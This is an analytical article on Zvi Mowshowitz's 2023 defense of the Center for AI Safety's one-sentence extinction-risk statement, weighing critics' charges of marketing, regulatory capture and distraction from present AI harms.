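# Zvi Mowshowitz's defense of the 2023 extinction-risk statement against its critics

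## The one-sentence statement and what Mowshowitz said it established

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word warning: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Statement contains no forecast, no account of how AI might kill everyone and no proposed law. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of the companies building the most advanced AI systems. Critics soon called it marketing, a bid for regulation that would favor those companies, a distraction from harms AI already causes, and a political mistake. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had signed the Statement, answered them over the next few weeks in his weekly newsletter on AI.

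David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, suggested using a single sentence, which he expected to draw wider agreement than a long letter. In a short preamble, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a brief statement might open up the discussion. CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and everyone knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh, and they may be keeping quiet for the same reason. If they all sign a public statement, each can see that the others are concerned and knows that they can see she is too.

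The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) highlights the most notable signers. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic; and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Over a hundred signers were professors of AI, some of them at Chinese universities, and others studied pandemics, climate change or nuclear technology. CAIS confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. It also noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

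Two governments responded within days. Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that "we must first mitigate its risks" to seize its opportunities. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this," that he had pressed AI companies on guardrails the week before, and that he had raised the matter at the G7 and would do so again in the United States. Neither used the word "extinction" in those remarks or promised a particular measure. Mowshowitz was still pleased, and wrote that this time no one at the White House had laughed at the question.

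His defense runs through several posts:

- "AI #14" (1 June 2023), the numbered roundup in which he reported the Statement and replied to the first wave of critics.
- *AI #15* (8 June 2023), where he argued that the sentence had been useful and noted an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen.
- "The Dial of Progress" (mid-June 2023), an essay on why Cowen and the investor Marc Andreessen were making arguments that he found bizarrely poor.
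- "AI #16" (15 June 2023), a roundup that touches on the related dispute over licensing AI models.

He returned to the 2023 statement in October 2025, comparing it with a different open letter in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

### What the wording commits a signer to

Mowshowitz put most weight on the word "extinction." The New York Times had used it in its headline, and he thought the press had for once focused on exactly the right thing. In the 1 June roundup he quoted a subtler reading by the economist Garett Jones, who praised the sentence as careful and found in it a dose of "Straussianism." The term refers to the philosopher Leo Strauss's view that some authors write one message on the surface and another between the lines. Jones observed that pandemics and nuclear wars come in many sizes, so the comparison with them covers a wide range of outcomes.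 He also observed that "mitigating" is a weak demand, because cutting a small risk in half counts as mitigating it.

Mowshowitz rejected the first, writing that Jones was reading in a claim that isn't there. He argued that the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war implies that AI risk is also very bad, but that "extinction" is "not at all ambiguous about outcomes." He is right about the grammar, since the sentence uses pandemics and nuclear war to indicate priority, not how many people AI might kill. Jones did have some excuse, though, because the Center for AI Safety's own press release had a headline placing the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War." That phrase compares size, and many people would survive most nuclear wars.

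Mowshowitz did not expect the word "extinction" to settle the matter. Daniel Eth, another commentator, had supposed that people who are repeatedly told they mean "extinction" metaphorically will eventually reply that they mean it literally. Mowshowitz predicted that even this reply would not help, and that somebody would then explain what "literal extinction" really stood for.

He accepted Jones's second observation and said that it was the point. Nobody has to think extinction likely in order to think that reducing its chance is worth the effort. He gave no figures for this, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive. The expected number of deaths, meaning the probability multiplied by the loss, is

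0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000.

Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% would save 40 million lives in expectation, about the population of Canada. A program that cut it only from 1% to 0.99% would still save 800,000. A person can therefore believe that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving AI and consistently sign the Statement.

The argument needs a probability that is not too small. At one in a million, the same multiplication gives 8,000 expected deaths, and halving the risk would save an expected 4,000 lives. That is a respectable aim for a health charity, but hardly a global priority next to pandemics. Someone who puts the odds that low could sign in good conscience only by also counting the generations who would never be born, or by some other reasoning that goes beyond the people now living. So Jones was right that "mitigating" allows for a small risk, but the words "global priority"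 limit how small it can be.

People often object that arguments multiplying a low probability by an enormous loss are a case of Pascal's mugging. In that puzzle from decision theory, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return, or threatens a fantastic harm. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however little credence you give him, he can name a number so big that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning, and they become suspicious of any argument that resembles it.

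Mowshowitz denied the resemblance to Pascal's mugging because the probability of extinction is too high. He wrote that even the "low end of plausible" estimates would justify action, and that these are far above the probabilities in the mugging. People buy insurance and build flood defenses against risks of around 1%. The stakes in the illustration are also fixed at the number of people alive, so nobody can inflate them to save the argument. This is a good answer to the charge that the form of the reasoning is defective. But a critic who thinks the probability is one in a billion could accept the reasoning and still decline to sign, because it doesn't show that the probability is 1%, or even 0.1%. Mowshowitz did not try to show that in this passage.

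Mowshowitz also read the Statement as implying that the world is doing too little about pandemics and nuclear war as well, a message he strongly endorsed. But a government that neglects pandemics could put AI alongside them and still neglect both. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, asked for more in the press release, calling for the same level of effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

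The roundup also includes George McGowan's view that the Statement used the strongest wording all the important signers would accept, so the important signer with the lowest estimate of the risk set the limit on its strength. If one signer thinks the chance of extinction is 1% and another thinks it is 80%, the organizers can publish only what the first will sign. Readers therefore can't infer the signers' average opinion from the text. Many signers may have been far more worried than the wording required, but the text doesn't show how many. The limit also applies only to people whose names the organizers were unwilling to lose, and the organizers went ahead without Meta.

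Mowshowitz did not comment on this observation, but it fits what he wrote a week later in *AI #15*. There he cited Shiri Dori-Hacohen's account of how much care it took to write the sentence and get such a varied group to sign it, and he concluded that keeping it short was much better. Any added clause about timing, mechanism or remedy would have given someone a reason to refuse.

### What the list of names refutes

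The same 8 June roundup contains his main evidence that the sentence had done some good. He wrote that people were still saying "the exact thing the sentence is here to invalidate" and considered it a knock-down argument. His example was a 2 June post by Lakshya Jain, who said he generally heard that AI was an existential threat and likely to cause human extinction only from people with no experience engineering AI or machine-learning algorithms. Alyssa Vance replied that this was false, citing the list of signers, which included the people who run "all the biggest labs," the field's founders and hundreds of academics. Mowshowitz then quoted Michael Vassar, who marveled that people kept making claims so easy to disprove.

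The reply succeeds against the reasoning behind Jain's post. Jain offered a claim about who believes in extinction risk as a reason to dismiss the belief, and the claim was wrong. Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had built some of the most important systems in the field. Anyone who wants to dismiss the worry as a layman's fear now has to explain why these three researchers share it.

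Vance's refutation of Jain is less complete if one takes Jain literally. Jain wrote about people who think extinction is *likely*, and signing the Statement did not commit anyone to that view. A signer who puts the chance at 1% is not a counterexample to his claim. The Statement's modest wording, which Mowshowitz defended against Jones and McGowan traced to the least worried signer, therefore makes the list of signers weaker evidence against Jain. To refute the literal claim, Vance would have needed the signers' own estimates. Some such estimates were public. In the 1 June roundup, Mowshowitz discussed Andrew Critch, a researcher who had worked on the problem for 12 years and put the probability of doom at about 80%.

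The list also can't show that the belief is true. Many well-informed people hold it, which is some evidence, but how much is hard to judge. CAIS verified that the people on its list had really signed, but the list doesn't record how many others declined or were never invited. Being good at building a system also doesn't make someone good at forecasting what its successors will do to the world, and a machine-learning professor may be no better placed to do that than a historian of technology. Mowshowitz used the list to rebut one bad argument against taking the danger seriously, which requires much less evidence than proving that the danger is real.

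He was less careful about how complete the agreement was. He introduced the Statement as signed by what one could reasonably call "everyone," then allowed a little later that it "isn't quite 'everyone' but also it kind of is everyone." His own roundup undercuts this. He reported that Andrew Ng, one of the best-known teachers of machine learning, wanted AI to go faster because it would help against pandemics, climate change and asteroids, and that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, was still trying to build human-level AI without much concern. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, also dismissed the risk. Vance's phrase "all the biggest labs" is therefore too strong as well, unless Meta's does not count as one. Jain's claim about "only" is still wrong, since a few eminent counterexamples are enough to refute it. But the Statement established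 that experts were seriously divided, with a great many of them worried, rather than that they had reached a consensus.

It is less clear how far CAIS succeeded in creating common knowledge. Jain was writing three days after the Statement made the front page of CNN's website, so either he had not seen it or it had not changed his mind. Mowshowitz took the persistence of such claims as a sign that the Statement was badly needed. It is equally a sign that the Statement had not yet created common knowledge, and that its immediate use was to give people like Vance a quick, checkable answer. Mowshowitz had never expected more from the critics. When Liron Shapira announced that the era of character assassination was over, Mowshowitz replied that it "won't end while humans live."

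In his October 2025 post on the new letter, Mowshowitz still called the Statement "a very good sentence." He described it as a statement of principles and "the creation of common knowledge," with no call for a pause or any particular law. He contrasted it with a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, that asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. He had declined to sign that letter, and he now thought it had weakened the Statement's effect, because opponents had used the letter ever since to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI. He also thought many people had become much worse on AI risk since 2023, and suggested it would be interesting to ask them to reaffirm what they had signed.

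## The objection that the warning is marketing or a bid for favorable regulation

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had signed a sentence implying that their own products might kill everyone, and critics asked what they stood to gain. Some thought the executives were advertising, since a product that could end humanity must be very powerful. Critics also suspected regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it regulates, often by shutting out smaller rivals. They often made both accusations at once, but the two need different evidence, because a company can use fear to promote its products while opposing regulation, or seek protective rules without using fear.

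### Fear as advertising

In the 1 June roundup, Mowshowitz quoted at length Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, who gave two reasons why AI developers might sound the alarm. One was that a far-fetched danger draws attention away from present harms that are costly to fix. The other was that developers want people to think AI is "very, very powerful," as if they had split the atom again, when in Calo's view their systems only use human data to guess words, pixels or sounds.

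*Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023), published in The Atlantic, made a similar case. The linguist Emily Bender told Wong that the extinction fear "makes the product seem more powerful," and Wong called it a tacit advertisement to investors. The columnist Brian Merchant had argued in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served the marketing strategy of someone in Altman's position, and the Los Angeles Times repeated the line in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023).

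Part of this objection already had a name. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a technology's advertised power and so helps to advertise it. The essay *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* applied the term to news coverage that repeated and inflamed the dramatic claims of a 2023 open letter on AI. Vice's June 2023 podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied it to talk of extinction, and its journalists admitted that they were often fond of criti-hype themselves.

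Calling a warning criti-hype assumes that the advertised power is exaggerated, and Wong's article relies on that assumption. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told him that AI systems were not undergoing "fundamental step changes," and he wrote that nothing Microsoft or Google offered could plausibly end civilization. But if AI could become powerful enough to kill everyone, the hazard is real whoever profits from the warning. The Statement was about a risk worth reducing, and its signers did not have to believe that any product on sale in 2023 was lethal.

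In a post included in the 1 June roundup, Christopher Manning of Stanford's AI laboratory complained of two loud groups. He accused "AI Safety" of building hype from existential risks, partly to distract from real harms, while developing AI at full speed. He used the word "criti-hype" for the other group, "AI Ethics," whose members, he said, see dangers everywhere and think it wisest not to use AI. Most people in the field, he wrote, belong to a quiet middle that expects engineering and regulation to contain the risks, as they had with electricity, cars and planes.

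Mowshowitz did not argue with Manning or answer the charge of hype. He complained about credit instead, telling his readers that people like Manning would never thank them, and would adopt their old position while treating them as crazy for having held it too early. He then quoted Sherjil Ozair of DeepMind, who found it funny that people were scrambling for a respectable center while ridiculing those who had made it respectable. "It's fine," Mowshowitz wrote. "Those who know, know." Manning's comparison to cars and planes also deserved a reply. Engineers made them safer by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to study an extinction. Yoshua Bengio made this point to Wong, saying that with an existential risk, "we may have one chance, and that's it."

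Mowshowitz answered the charge that the warning was marketing mostly by quoting other people's jokes. The statistician Nate Silver called it the kind of theory that sounds wise after two glasses of chardonnay. The journalist Dylan Matthews described the supposed plan as raising money for a wildly successful company by signing a petition saying it might cause human extinction. In *AI #12*, his mid-May roundup, Mowshowitz had quoted a commenter named Toby, who joked that cigarette and fossil fuel companies must have played down the risks of their products to avoid hype. The jokes contain a real argument, which is that companies with dangerous products have strong reasons to deny the danger, because admitting it scares customers and invites lawsuits.

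Wong drew the opposite lesson from the same industries. He compared the AI executives to tobacco companies, oil magnates and Facebook, which he said had deflected anger by saying they had begged for regulation. He cited Mark Zuckerberg, who told Congress in 2018 that he would welcome "the right regulation," and Sam Bankman-Fried, who asked for clear cryptocurrency rules in early 2022 and was under arrest for fraud by the end of the year. Mowshowitz had already conceded both cases in *AI #12*, where he wrote that companies normally resist regulation but that Facebook and Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, were exceptions. Wong's quotations show both men asking for rules, but neither suggesting that his product might wipe out humanity, so they support the charge of regulatory capture better than the idea that warning of extinction helps sell a product.

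David Marcus gave Silver a better answer. If AI is that powerful, he asked, doesn't it take enormous investment to "win the race"? Silver's joke works if the audience is customers, who would rather not buy something that may kill them, but investors and governments may worry more about coming second. Mowshowitz quoted the question and replied with a song lyric. A week later, in *AI #15*, he quoted Holly Elmore asking for the strongest version of the theory that lethal AI is good publicity. Marcus's reply had already given him a fairly strong version, but Mowshowitz said only that promoting AI as lethal wouldn't have been his move either.

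Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in Obsolete in December 2024, found that Elon Musk was the only current leader of a Big Tech firm to have said explicitly that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose market value had grown from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, compared AI to a microwave oven. If extinction talk attracts money, the executives with the most to gain from AI should be keen to engage in it.

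Lovely also found that the labs' leaders had softened their warnings. In 2015 Altman had called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct," and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. Amodei published a 14,000-word essay in October 2024 on how well things could go with AI.

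This counts against the view that the AI industry prefers to market itself by warning of doom. It counts less strongly against a narrower theory, that a lab needs attention when it is young and calm once it is established. Lovely allowed for this when he wrote that AI companies no longer needed doomsday fears to attract investors and engineers, if they ever had. One of his readers suggested that executives disagree about the risk because their companies have different market strategies.

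Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, found the industry's apocalyptic voices "harder to dismiss" but still held that the executives' alarm had made for "perversely excellent marketing." Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* makes the same charge and adds that executives who once spread alarm are now telling everyone to calm down. Its example is Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who criticized some of the public conversation after an attack on Altman's home. This shift could reflect either a new sales pitch or a real change of mind.

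### What a signature says about the signer

Haydn Belfield, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, replied to Calo that he had counted more than 250 university professors on the list. He called them the vast majority of signers and said they had no incentive to hype a company's products. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350. If both men were counting the same list, about 70% of signers were professors, which is a clear majority but not quite the vast one Belfield claimed.

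A signature is good evidence of sincerity when the signer would have been unlikely to sign without believing the sentence. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(signs, if sincere) ÷ P(signs, if insincere).

The odds of sincerity after the signature equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. The figures below are invented for illustration, and each case starts from even odds.

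| Signer | Chance of signing if sincere | Chance of signing if insincere | Likelihood ratio | Probability of sincerity afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | 67% |
| Chief executive, if the warning is bad advertising | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 86% |
| Professor with nothing to sell | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 94% |
| Professor who may gain funding or prestige | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 75% |

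A signature from a professor with nothing to sell is much stronger evidence than one from a chief executive, even though a sincere professor is only half as likely to sign as a sincere executive. Silver and Matthews were in effect arguing for the second row of the table, in which a cynical executive would keep quiet. Someone who thinks extinction talk is excellent advertising would raise the insincere executive's chance of signing to 0.60, which would make the ratio 1, and the signature would not be evidence either way.

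Belfield's claim of "no incentive" is too strong. An opinion writer in the magazine Undark argued that AI scientists also benefit when the public thinks AI could end human existence, because it makes their work seem important. The same writer expected action on extinction to include donations to computer science labs "willing to speak the language of longtermism," the view that the far future matters enormously. That moves some professors from the third row toward the fourth. But these incentives don't explain why Geoffrey Hinton quit Google that spring so that he could speak freely about the dangers. People who didn't believe the warning would rarely give up such a job to make it, so resigning is better evidence of sincerity than adding a name to the statement.

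Belfield's count is therefore an answer to the claim that the Statement is a corporate production. It is weak evidence about the executives, because the professors who signed could be honest even if Altman is not.

Mowshowitz took more interest in the signers' sincerity than Calo did. Calo acknowledged that many of them held a "sincere, good faith belief," and Mowshowitz found it amusing that Calo could say this while also accusing them of favoring their businesses. Calo was right that the two can go together, because an executive may believe several true things about AI and repeat most often the one that helps the company.

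Some critics thought the signers were lying. The writer Mike Solana asked why anyone who believed in extinction would still be building AI, and concluded that nearly everyone outside "a handful of Bay Area rationalists" was pretending in order to seem important. Bender asked Wong the same question. *AI #15* gives several possible answers from a list by Daniel Eth: a researcher may think that AI is coming anyway and will be safer if she builds it, that her own project reduces the danger, or that the potential benefits are worth the risk. Mowshowitz added money and career. Continuing to build AI is therefore poor evidence of whether someone believes the warning, since both the worried and the cynical have reasons to do it.

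While other critics accused companies, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa accused effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. The movement had lost much of its reputation after the downfall of Bankman-Fried, a prominent supporter. Giansiracusa claimed that its members then promoted warnings of extinction from AI to show the world the movement's value. Silver answered that this would be "a hell of long con," because effective altruists and the related rationalist community had been talking about AI risk for 10 or 20 years. Mowshowitz added that AI risk had been their leading cause for many years before the scandal.

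That refutes Giansiracusa's chronology. Altman's 2015 warning also came almost a year before OpenAI's formal founding, so he cannot have invented the idea to promote ChatGPT. But he could have held the view honestly since 2015 and still have chosen to publicize it in May 2023 because it was useful then.

### Rules that shut out rivals

The charge that the signatories wanted favorable regulation is better supported than the marketing charge. Denver Riggleman, a former Republican congressman, took the Statement to mean "Let's regulate so WE can dominate," and doubted that the chief executives would stop development or wait for legislation. Beff Jezos, an anonymous account that advocated faster AI development, wrote that the executives who had joined those worried about AI all owned significant portions of the leading AI companies and wanted to keep others from following them. Grant Gallagher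 argued in Newsweek that powerful companies were seeking rules under which smaller firms without political connections would risk penalties for loosely defined misinformation.

Other critics questioned the organizers' funding and the Statement's omissions. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called CAIS's funding opaque and speculated that the campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. CAIS did not immediately respond to the Los Angeles Times's questions about its funding. In Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023), the journalist Natasha Lomas observed that the Statement asked policymakers to focus on risk while OpenAI was funding experiments in "democratic processes for steering AI." Those experiments were small, with ten grants of $100,000 each. Lomas also contrasted the Statement with a pause, which she said would risk "freezing OpenAI's lead."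 But a company that only wanted to keep its lead might have welcomed a pause.

Mowshowitz answered sarcastically that the signers were "so crafty they didn't even mention regulations at all." The one-sentence statement indeed doesn't mention regulation, and the reason was innocent. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Hendrycks of CAIS said that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message."

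The executives, however, had already been talking about regulation. Two weeks before the statement, Altman had asked the Senate for a new agency and mandatory licenses for powerful models. Wong noted that AI companies had also spent many millions of dollars lobbying Congress in the first three months of 2023. A warning that proposes no policy leaves the choice to whoever takes part in the policy discussions, and these companies could afford to take part. Whittaker expected them to "shape, hollow out, and effectively sabotage" any new agency.

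Within about a week of the statement, CAIS published three proposals, which *AI #15* reproduces. One was to hold developers legally liable for harms caused by their systems. It drew on a policy brief from the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker had co-founded. The brief warned against letting large developers shift responsibility to smaller companies, so a group acting for the large labs would have been unlikely to draw on it.

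Mowshowitz answered Beff Jezos with "Blatantly untrue" and gave no argument, although he had one available for Altman. In *AI #12* he had pointed out that Altman took no salary and held no equity in OpenAI, which is hard to reconcile with Jezos's "all" if Altman is one of the executives meant. But Altman could want OpenAI to win without owning equity in it. Jezos was also replying to a post that named Hassabis, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Musk, and Mowshowitz said nothing about what those three owned.

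*AI #12* discusses regulatory capture more carefully than Mowshowitz's other writing. He wrote that it was reasonable to presume, until proven otherwise, that any chief executive testifying to Congress is saying what is good for the company. He did not think this was the main motive of Altman, who had suggested that licensing should begin only above a threshold of computing power or capability, to avoid shutting out newcomers and open-source models. The economist Robin Hanson objected that people's views on dominant firms seeking regulation shouldn't depend much on how sincere a chief executive seems. Mowshowitz agreed in principle, but thought that sincerity mattered once critics were using the supposed lack of it as evidence.

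When Senator Josh Hawley said at the same hearing that industries inevitably capture the agencies that regulate them, Mowshowitz commented, "True, although in this case I'm fine with it." He didn't explain the remark, but the rest of the post suggests why. He thought most regulation was foolish and said he would oppose regulating AI too if he saw no risk of AI killing everyone or taking control of the future. Given that risk, rules that slow development can be useful even when they are bad economics. In June he told Gallagher much the same thing, that the worry about capture was correct in general and that many people who wanted AI regulation accepted it but were arguing for an exception.

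The exception works only if the captured rules still constrain the companies that captured them. A licensing system that keeps out small competitors may reduce the number of labs racing to build dangerous systems, but it does nothing about the danger from the labs that already have licenses, which in May 2023 were building the most capable models. If those labs write the safety tests, the public gets higher prices and weaker competition without the protection that was supposed to justify them.

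Mowshowitz came closer to addressing this problem in two later remarks. When Microsoft proposed licenses covering applications, powerful models and data centers, he called the plan more expansive than Altman's and "more plausibly part of an attempted ladder pull." Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, had signed the Statement. A week later Mowshowitz reported that David Krueger, who had suggested the single sentence, feared "pure regulatory capture," mainly because nobody yet knew how to write rules that would make AI safe. Mowshowitz replied that people needed to work that out quickly. Capture could happen without anyone lying, since legislators who take an honest warning seriously but have no reliable safety test to require may adopt whatever the companies offer them. *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, in Kantrowitz's newsletter Big Technology, similarly allows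 that people may reach their conclusions about extinction in good faith while others exploit them.

### What the companies did next

Days after his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the European Union if the bloc's new AI rules proved too strict, then tweeted after a backlash that the company had no plans to leave. Bender took this as a sign that sensible regulation threatened the business. Mowshowitz had a much lower opinion of the draft rules. In *AI #12*, he understood them to effectively ban open-source models and stop American companies from letting outside programmers build on theirs, and he thought them incredibly stupid as consumer protection. Whether Altman's threat looks hypocritical or reasonable depends on what one thinks of the rules.

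California's Senate Bill 1047 provided a clearer test. Lovely called it the first real attempt in the United States to impose binding safety rules on AI. Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Opposition from Google and OpenAI, whose AI leaders had signed the Statement, counts against the simple version of the capture theory, in which the leading labs want heavy regulation because only they can afford it. Their opposition fits Whittaker's version much better, because a company that calls for regulation in general but opposes a binding bill may be hoping to control the rules or to have none. Lovely concluded that most of the industry did not want regulation, despite what it had said.

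CAIS has since made the same accusation against one of the labs. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, CAIS and a broad group of signers released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic uses "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public," has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has "lobbied for self-serving regulation." Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that CAIS led the statement, that more than 1,000 people had signed it, and that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the offering at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

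The 2026 statement makes both accusations that critics made in 2023. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, listed its signers, who include Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon, the founder of Extropic) and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long worried about extinction from AI. The organizers called the coalition rare in Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

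Kantrowitz's suspicion that CAIS was helping AI executives get the regulation they wanted is hard to reconcile with an attack on one of their companies just before its share sale. Some signers do have commercial interests, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded Musk's xAI and now runs another AI company. The text accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture but doesn't specify which regulation it lobbied for, so readers can't judge the accusation from the text alone. But the text also treats Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI as a reason to condemn the company for racing to build it. It accepts that a warning can be both true and good for business, a possibility Mowshowitz had laughed at in Calo's argument.

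## The objection that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Many critics thought the Statement, even if honest, would draw attention away from present harms, which they considered more pressing. These are the harms that AI already does or soon will do through bias, fraud, misinformation and lost jobs. Mowshowitz calls them "mundane," though he admitted in *AI #15* that he had no feedback on whether the word worked.

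### The argument from urgency

The most careful version of the objection appeared on the day CAIS released the Statement. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accepted that recent progress might have made extinction more likely, but denied that preventing it was a global priority. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, Jeremy Howard works at the AI education group fast.ai, and Arvind Narayanan studies the effects of AI on society. Their argument has four steps:

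1. A global priority should be urgent as well as important.
2. Most signers think that runaway AI is some way off, and that it will take a scientific advance nobody can foresee.
3. Existing AI already causes harm, and it will worsen inequality and help governments and companies restrict freedom. People can reduce these harms now, without waiting for the advance.
4. Present harms should therefore come first.

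The second step is a guess about other people's beliefs. The three writers supported it by noting that the signers were not demanding an immediate shutdown. The writers did not want to ignore extreme risks, and they favored precautions against dangers that had not yet appeared, along with new institutions that could reduce present harms and adapt to later ones. They also asked why anyone should trust a society to control future AI if it won't deal with the AI it has.

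The conclusion depends on what "urgent" means. A problem can be urgent because the harm is close or because prevention has to start soon. If runaway AI were 20 years away and learning to control it took 25, the work would already be five years late. The second meaning matters more for extinction, since nobody can repair the damage afterward. Being unable to foresee an advance is also a poor reason to assume it is far away. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, who expected human-level AI within ten years, suggested dropping the phrase "long-term risk" because extinction might be a short-term risk too.

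Lazar and colleagues also argued that a "rogue human" using AI could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. This makes the danger broader and nearer, so it isn't a reason to postpone dealing with it. The Statement's wording covers such a person because it refers to extinction "from AI" without specifying how it would happen. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat misuse, including AI-assisted biological weapons, as one of the two main routes to extinction.

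The third step is the strongest. In 2023 an auditor could test a hiring program for bias, but nobody knew how to control a machine smarter than its makers. A government with a fixed budget can reasonably spend more of it on problems it knows how to address. But research is how the control problem would become manageable, and someone has to fund that research before the methods exist.

Swoboda and colleagues report that in June 2023 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the extinction narrative a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI startup Cohere, also thought the debate was a distraction, though he was directly criticizing the March pause letter rather than the Statement. Mollman (2023) reports in *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd use’* that Gomez wanted people to discuss automated accounts that flood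 social media with a single opinion, and chatbots that give medical advice without a doctor's oversight.

Gomez considered a takeover by superintelligent AI exceptionally improbable. If he is right, time spent on it is largely wasted, even if no one neglects bot farms as a result, but few people would call it a distraction if he is wrong. Much of the dispute about attention is therefore about how likely a takeover is, and both sides can avoid that question by arguing over whether the topic is a "distraction".

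### "Yes, and"

Hendrycks of CAIS replied to the critics that societies can manage several risks at once. Daniel Eth made a tactical version of the point in *AI #15*. He was surprised that so few skeptics said they doubted the extinction risk but liked some of the proposed policies, such as audits and licensing. He thought someone who cares about other AI risks would achieve more by answering "yes, and" than "no, but."

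Mowshowitz gave a deeper reason for caring about both present harms and extinction in the 1 June roundup. Critch had argued that protecting the "fabric of society" is part of protecting against extinction, because a society in disarray will not take sensible action. Mowshowitz agreed, and added that people who have lost their jobs and can't trust what they see may have little reason to care about humanity's future, and may decide that building more powerful AI is their least bad option. He wrote that "everything counts," and wanted to limit mass unemployment and deepfakes, build more houses, and make it easier to have children.

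Researchers on the other side of the dispute had made a similar connection. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could worsen other existential risks, even if nobody builds a runaway system. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* recommends refocusing on present concerns, partly because this would also help counter longer-term existential risks. To resist that recommendation, Mowshowitz needs the further premise that work on present harms is not enough by itself. He believed this, and he expected methods that make today's systems reliable to fail on systems smarter than people.

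Mowshowitz also said that, in his experience, people who didn't care about extinction were much more dismissive of the other side's concerns. He complained that they kept warning of distraction when they could have argued for including other priorities as well. Gomez and Gebru fit that description, but Lazar and colleagues fit it less well, since they gave extreme risks a place in the discussion. Later that June, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, called for cooperation with people worried about extinction. Mowshowitz welcomed this, though he expected the usual remedies for algorithmic bias to backfire.

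Mowshowitz could also be dismissive. When a Google DeepMind executive described the company's approach to safety without addressing extinction, Mowshowitz wrote on 15 June that none of it had anything to do with "us not dying," although by his own account of the fabric of society, some of it might have been relevant to survival.

### What a coalition is for

Yo Shavit, a researcher in AI governance, thought the people worried about extinction were celebrating too early. In a post that Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #15*, he said that building coalitions with people who disagreed would be harder than getting attention had been, and that gloating over media coverage was "pissing them off." He advised settling for most of what they wanted while it was on offer, and listed measures that many skeptics already supported: legal liability, audits and certification of models, reporting of the largest training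 runs, and funding for safety research.

Jess Whittlestone, who also works on AI policy, strongly agreed. She was pleased that extreme risks were getting attention, but disheartened by the growing hostility between the two groups. She thought both groups could campaign for closer oversight of AI companies, and that a coalition was the best chance of preventing harm now and later.

Mowshowitz accepted the measures but asked whether they were three-quarters of a loaf or "almost nothing, in the sense of how much it helps us not be dead." He would accept a defense of a weak measure on the grounds either that it might prepare the way for a stronger one or that it might make extinction slightly less likely. He would not accept being told that he was unrealistic. He wrote that a coalition for one goal can be very good or very bad strategy for someone who mostly cares about another.

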